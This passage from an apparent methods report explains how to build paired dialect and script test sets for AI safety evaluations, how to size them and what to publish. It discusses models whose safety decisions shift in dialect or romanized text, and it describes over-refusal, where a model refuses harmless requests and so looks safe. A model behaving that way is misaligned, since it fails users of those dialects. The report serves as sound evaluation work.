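Country labels are also coarse. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares two varieties within Egypt using sentences that differ in a single feature, such as *ana* or *ani* for "I", with ungrammatical versions as a control. Recording each writer's home city would take almost no effort and would let a tester check later for differences between varieties labelled "Egyptian".

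### Ways of producing the prompts

No method gives natural wording, exact matching and low cost all at once.

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Native authors | Real wording | Expensive, and requests may not match |
| Machine translation | Cheap and roughly matched | Too little mixing of languages |
| Rule-based conversion | Changes only the listed features | Exaggerated or dated grammar |
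| Generated dialogue | Cheap, with several turns | Depends on a model's knowledge of the dialect |
| Transliteration tools | Change only the script | Too regular a spelling |
| Real logs | Real wording and real shares | Unmatched, with few harmful requests |

Native speakers can write matched prompts from a short description of the request, including its aim and level of detail. A description is better than an MSA sentence, which writers would tend to follow word for word. A second speaker then checks that the request is the same in every version. A cheaper compromise is to have speakers edit drafts. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) used generation, human revision, translation and post-editing to produce matched dialogues in MSA and 13 dialects.

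Unedited machine translation misses some of what makes a message sound local. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a small model trained to translate English dialogue into Arabic dialects. The model used 58% as many Latin-script words as human translators did in Tunisian and Moroccan, 48% as many in Lebanese and 35% as many in Egyptian. It largely avoided Modern Standard Arabic grammar words, so its output could pass a simple check for dialect and still contain too little French or English.

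For English, a program can convert prompts by applying grammatical rules. Multi-VALUE, published in 2023 by Ziems, Held and colleagues, does this to standard English using eWAVE, an atlas of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. This method suits paired tests because it is repeatable, works on harmful prompts without refusals and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. But the atlas covers only grammar, so it omits British vocabulary such as "flat" and spellings such as "colour". It also doesn't show when a speaker would use a feature in writing.

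In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, who were linguists where possible, to re-rate the atlas's features for eight dialects of English besides standard American. The new ratings of what users write matched the atlas for only 34% of features. This counts against using the atlas unedited, whether a fixed program or a language model applies the rules. AAE speakers' middling ratings of Mire and colleagues' rule-based conversion also count against it.

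DialectLLM, the team's own method, has a language model write a conversation in standard American English and then rewrite it in each dialect, changing vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. The system always applies features rated obligatory, applies common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30%, and never uses features that the dialect lacks. This avoids a fault of older conversions, which filled prompts with every known feature of a dialect.

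Native speakers preferred the results in almost 99% of comparisons with Trans-EnV, an earlier method in which a language model applied the atlas's rules. But Trans-EnV is easy to beat, since it produced "Thou have any tips" as modern Irish English, and the comparison doesn't show that speakers would mistake the new text for a real person's. Better evidence is that training Qwen 3 8B on the generated dialogues raised its accuracy at identifying six dialects in naturally occurring text from 38.9% to 58.3%, so the dialogues must contain some genuine features of those dialects.

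The raters also distinguished how users write from how a chatbot should write. For some dialects, they thought a model should avoid up to 90% of the atlas's features in its replies. A safety test needs the features that users produce, but a model isn't at fault for answering a dialect prompt in fairly standard English.

Another approach is to restyle real prompts. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had language models rewrite messages from WildChat and other collections in the style of invented users, varying punctuation, typing errors and the amount of code-switching. A judge model found that 96.6% of conversations kept their intent. Under a stricter check, only about three quarters of messages made exactly the same request, and others had gained or lost content. That may be acceptable for training data, but in a paired test designed to detect a change in 2% of prompts,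 content differences in a quarter of them could hide the effect of style. Doan and colleagues do not claim that the dialects are authentic.

Code-switched text generated by models has recognisable faults. According to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), models often put Devanagari script into mixed Hindi and English, which people mostly type in Latin letters. Speakers found the generated text more polished than the originals, and they found the Bengali bookish.

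Transliteration tools isolate script well but make spelling too regular. In Keleg and colleagues' survey, each word had an average of 3.8 to 6.6 spellings, depending on the dialect. Egyptians wrote the word for "law" as *qanoon*, *qanon*, *kanoon*, *kanon*, *qanun* and *qanuun*. A tester could have three speakers romanize each prompt independently and use all three versions. This would also show how much a model's decision depends on spelling alone.

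Real logs contain wording that prompt writers would not think of, but harmful requests are rare, and those in a particular dialect are rarer. If 1% of Arabic messages were harmful and 5% of those were in Moroccan Arabic written in Latin letters, a tester would need about 100,000 Arabic messages to find 50 such requests. Logs work better as a reference than as a source of test prompts. Prompt writers can read ordinary messages in a dialect before they start, and a tester can compare the length, spelling and language mixing of the test prompts with those of real messages.

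### Checking the text

Speakers should judge naturalness and equivalence separately, because a fluent prompt may still ask for something slightly different from the version it is meant to match. The fairest check of naturalness is to mix the test prompts with real messages, have speakers rate them all without knowing which are which, and compare the ratings. To check equivalence, speakers can read both versions of a prompt and say whether they have the same aim, ask for the same detail and are equally serious.

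If speakers read 50 random pairs and find no faults, up to about 6% of all pairs could still be faulty (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 faultless pairs. Not every faulty pair changes a model's decision, but a tester measuring a shift of 2 percentage points should check closer to 300 pairs than 50.

Published quality figures can also mislead. For *Indi-RomCoM*, the benchmark of romanized Indian languages mixed with English, Das and colleagues list Cohen's kappa under naturalness, from 0.48 for Bengali to 0.91 for Gujarati. Kappa measures agreement between raters, so it could be high even if both raters found many prompts stilted. The fidelity score is based on a letter-by-letter comparison of each mixed prompt with its English source, so a prompt that keeps more English scores higher.

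Dialect is a matter of degree, so a numerical score can describe it better than a label. The Arabic Level of Dialectness (ALDi) scale runs from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for very informal dialect, with formal colloquial speech at 0.33 and ordinary colloquial speech at 0.67. Keleg and colleagues used people's ratings on this scale to select tweets for their study. A safety tester could score both versions of each prompt and exclude pairs with nearly equal scores.

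The scores would also help show whether dialect causes a shift. If it does, the shift should be larger in pairs that are further apart on the scale. A translation fault that affects all pairs alike would not produce that pattern, although a fault that grows with informality, such as blunter wording, could. ALDi doesn't identify the region or show that a sentence sounds natural, so speakers' judgements would still be needed.

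For mixed text, the usual measure is the code-mixing index:

*index = 1 − (words in the main language / all words that belong to a language)*

A sentence with eight Hindi words and two English ones scores 0.2, and a mixture of two languages cannot exceed 0.5. Das and colleagues use the same name for the share of English words they replaced, which reaches 0.98 in their toxicity task. The two scales aren't comparable, so a paper should give the formula it uses.

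Measuring the mixing in prompts can also show that a label doesn't describe the text. In the same benchmark, the logical inference prompts labelled 25% mixing average 0.004, which is practically plain English, while the toxicity prompts with that label average 0.85, so results for "25% mixing" combine two very different levels of mixing.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs a test needs depends on how often the outcome changes. Suppose 3% of requests get a safe reply in MSA and an unsafe one in dialect, and 1% go the other way. Call these shares *a* and *b*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of pairs is

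*n = [1.96 √(a + b) + 0.84 √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²*

With *a* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.01, this gives about 780 pairs. The tester would expect about 23 to become unsafe, 8 to become safe and the other 749 to stay the same. The exact McNemar test is slightly stricter and needs perhaps 10% more pairs.

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. If another 2% of requests get an unsafe reply in both varieties, the rates are 3% in MSA and 5% in dialect. Detecting that difference with unrelated prompts would take about 1,500 in each variety, or 3,000 in total, compared with 1,560 with paired prompts.

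Fifty prompts per category are far too few to draw conclusions about a single category. At these rates, only two of the 50 pairs would be expected to change, but significance requires at least six changes in the same direction. Pooling all eleven categories gives 550 pairs per dialect and about a 65% chance of detecting the overall shift. Using 71 prompts per category instead of 50 raises the total to 781 pairs per dialect, and the ten-form design then has 15,620 prompts, including the twins.

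Results for each harm category require a much larger sample. The last row of the table uses a significance level of 5% divided by eleven, which is a simple and strict way to correct for running eleven tests.

| Aim, for one dialect | Pairs per category | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| One overall result | 71 | 781 |
| A result for each of eleven categories | 780 | about 8,600 |
| The same, corrected for eleven tests | 1,350 | about 14,900 |

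*SalamahBench* is large enough to detect overall shifts, but several of its categories have only 100 to 200 requests, enough to detect only large shifts. A category with 71 pairs has an 80% chance of reaching significance, before any correction, only if about 16% of its requests become unsafe and 2% become safe.

A tester may need even more pairs if the model's safety is unstable or if it rarely fails. If 6% of pairs become unsafe and 4% become safe, the net shift is still 2 points, but detecting it takes about 1,960 pairs. Fanar 2 was roughly this unstable on nonviolent crimes in Egyptian Arabic. For a model that rarely fails, the shares might be 0.6% and 0.2%, and the tester would need about 3,900 pairs. Testing the best current models probably requires about that many pairs, or harder prompts.

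These calculations assume that each pair uses a different request. Ten rewordings of one request add less information than ten different requests, because a model tends to respond to the rewordings in similar ways.

### What to report

| Item | Figures to publish |
|---|---|
| Results by variety | The unsafe response rate in each form, and the number of pairs that changed in each direction |
| Comprehension | The share of replies in each form that misread the prompt |
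| Over-refusal | Refusals of the harmless twins in each form |
| Judge accuracy | Recall and false-positive rate against human labels in each form |
| Uncertainty | An interval for every rate and every shift |

Two rates can be equal while many pairs change in both directions, so an evaluation needs to report the changed pairs as well as the rates. Publishing the pairs also lets others run the significance test. Readers can use the comprehension figure to correct the rates for misread prompts, and the judge's error rates to check whether a gap could be an artefact of scoring.

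Confidence intervals have to account for the pairing between versions of the same request, because treating the versions as unrelated would give intervals of the wrong width. Abdelnasser and colleagues randomly resampled the requests in their data 20,000 times, keeping the six versions of each request together, and recalculated the shift each time.

A report should also state how many replies the tester collected per prompt. Khullar and colleagues ran a Qwen 3 model at several levels of randomness and found that its triage labels changed more often for romanized messages than for native script. Collecting one reply per prompt with randomness switched off, as in *SalamahBench*, takes little compute and is repeatable. But chatbots normally run with some randomness, and a model that is less stable in one script would occasionally give bad answers to more of the people who write in it. Running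 even a tenth of the prompts five times would reveal any large difference in stability.

Readers can apply the same list to a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. A row labelled "Arabic" is hard to interpret unless the card also specifies whether the prompts were in MSA or dialect, which script they used and who wrote them. The MLCommons hazard list defines twelve kinds of harmful response but doesn't specify the form of the language, so two tests can both follow it and use quite different Arabic. Governments that test a model jointly need to agree on the variety, script and register in each language before they compare results. Otherwise, a difference between Arabic and Malay may only reflect that one team wrote formally and the other casually.

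### Cost against coverage

People's time limits the design more than computing does. With ten forms and 71 prompts per category, the design needs fewer than a third as many replies as *SalamahBench*. Zaghouani and colleagues' teams wrote about 4,000 prompts a week, so writing 15,620 at that pace would take roughly four weeks, or longer if the prompts must be matched. To check the judge on 240 replies in each form, two people would have to label 2,400 replies.

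When money is short, I think it is better to drop dialects than harmless twins, even though dropping the twins would halve the number of prompts. Without twins, a model that refuses everything in Moroccan Arabic looks perfectly safe there. With fewer dialects, the remaining results can still be interpreted, and the report can list the dialects it leaves out. Dropping harm categories also works, as long as the headline doesn't then refer to safety in general.

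Testing in two stages makes better use of a limited budget. The tester first runs edited machine translations in all 16 forms, with perhaps 20 harmful requests per category and their twins, which makes 7,040 prompts. With 220 pairs per comparison, the tester can detect a shift of about 5 points if few pairs change in the opposite direction. Native authors then write full sets for the forms with the largest apparent gaps. These sets have to be new because the gaps in the first stage are partly due to chance.

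Translated prompts may miss problems caused by real spelling and mixing, and this plan would not test a form further once it passed the first stage. Native authors could also write a full set of prompts for one or two randomly chosen forms that passed, to show how often the first stage misses such problems.
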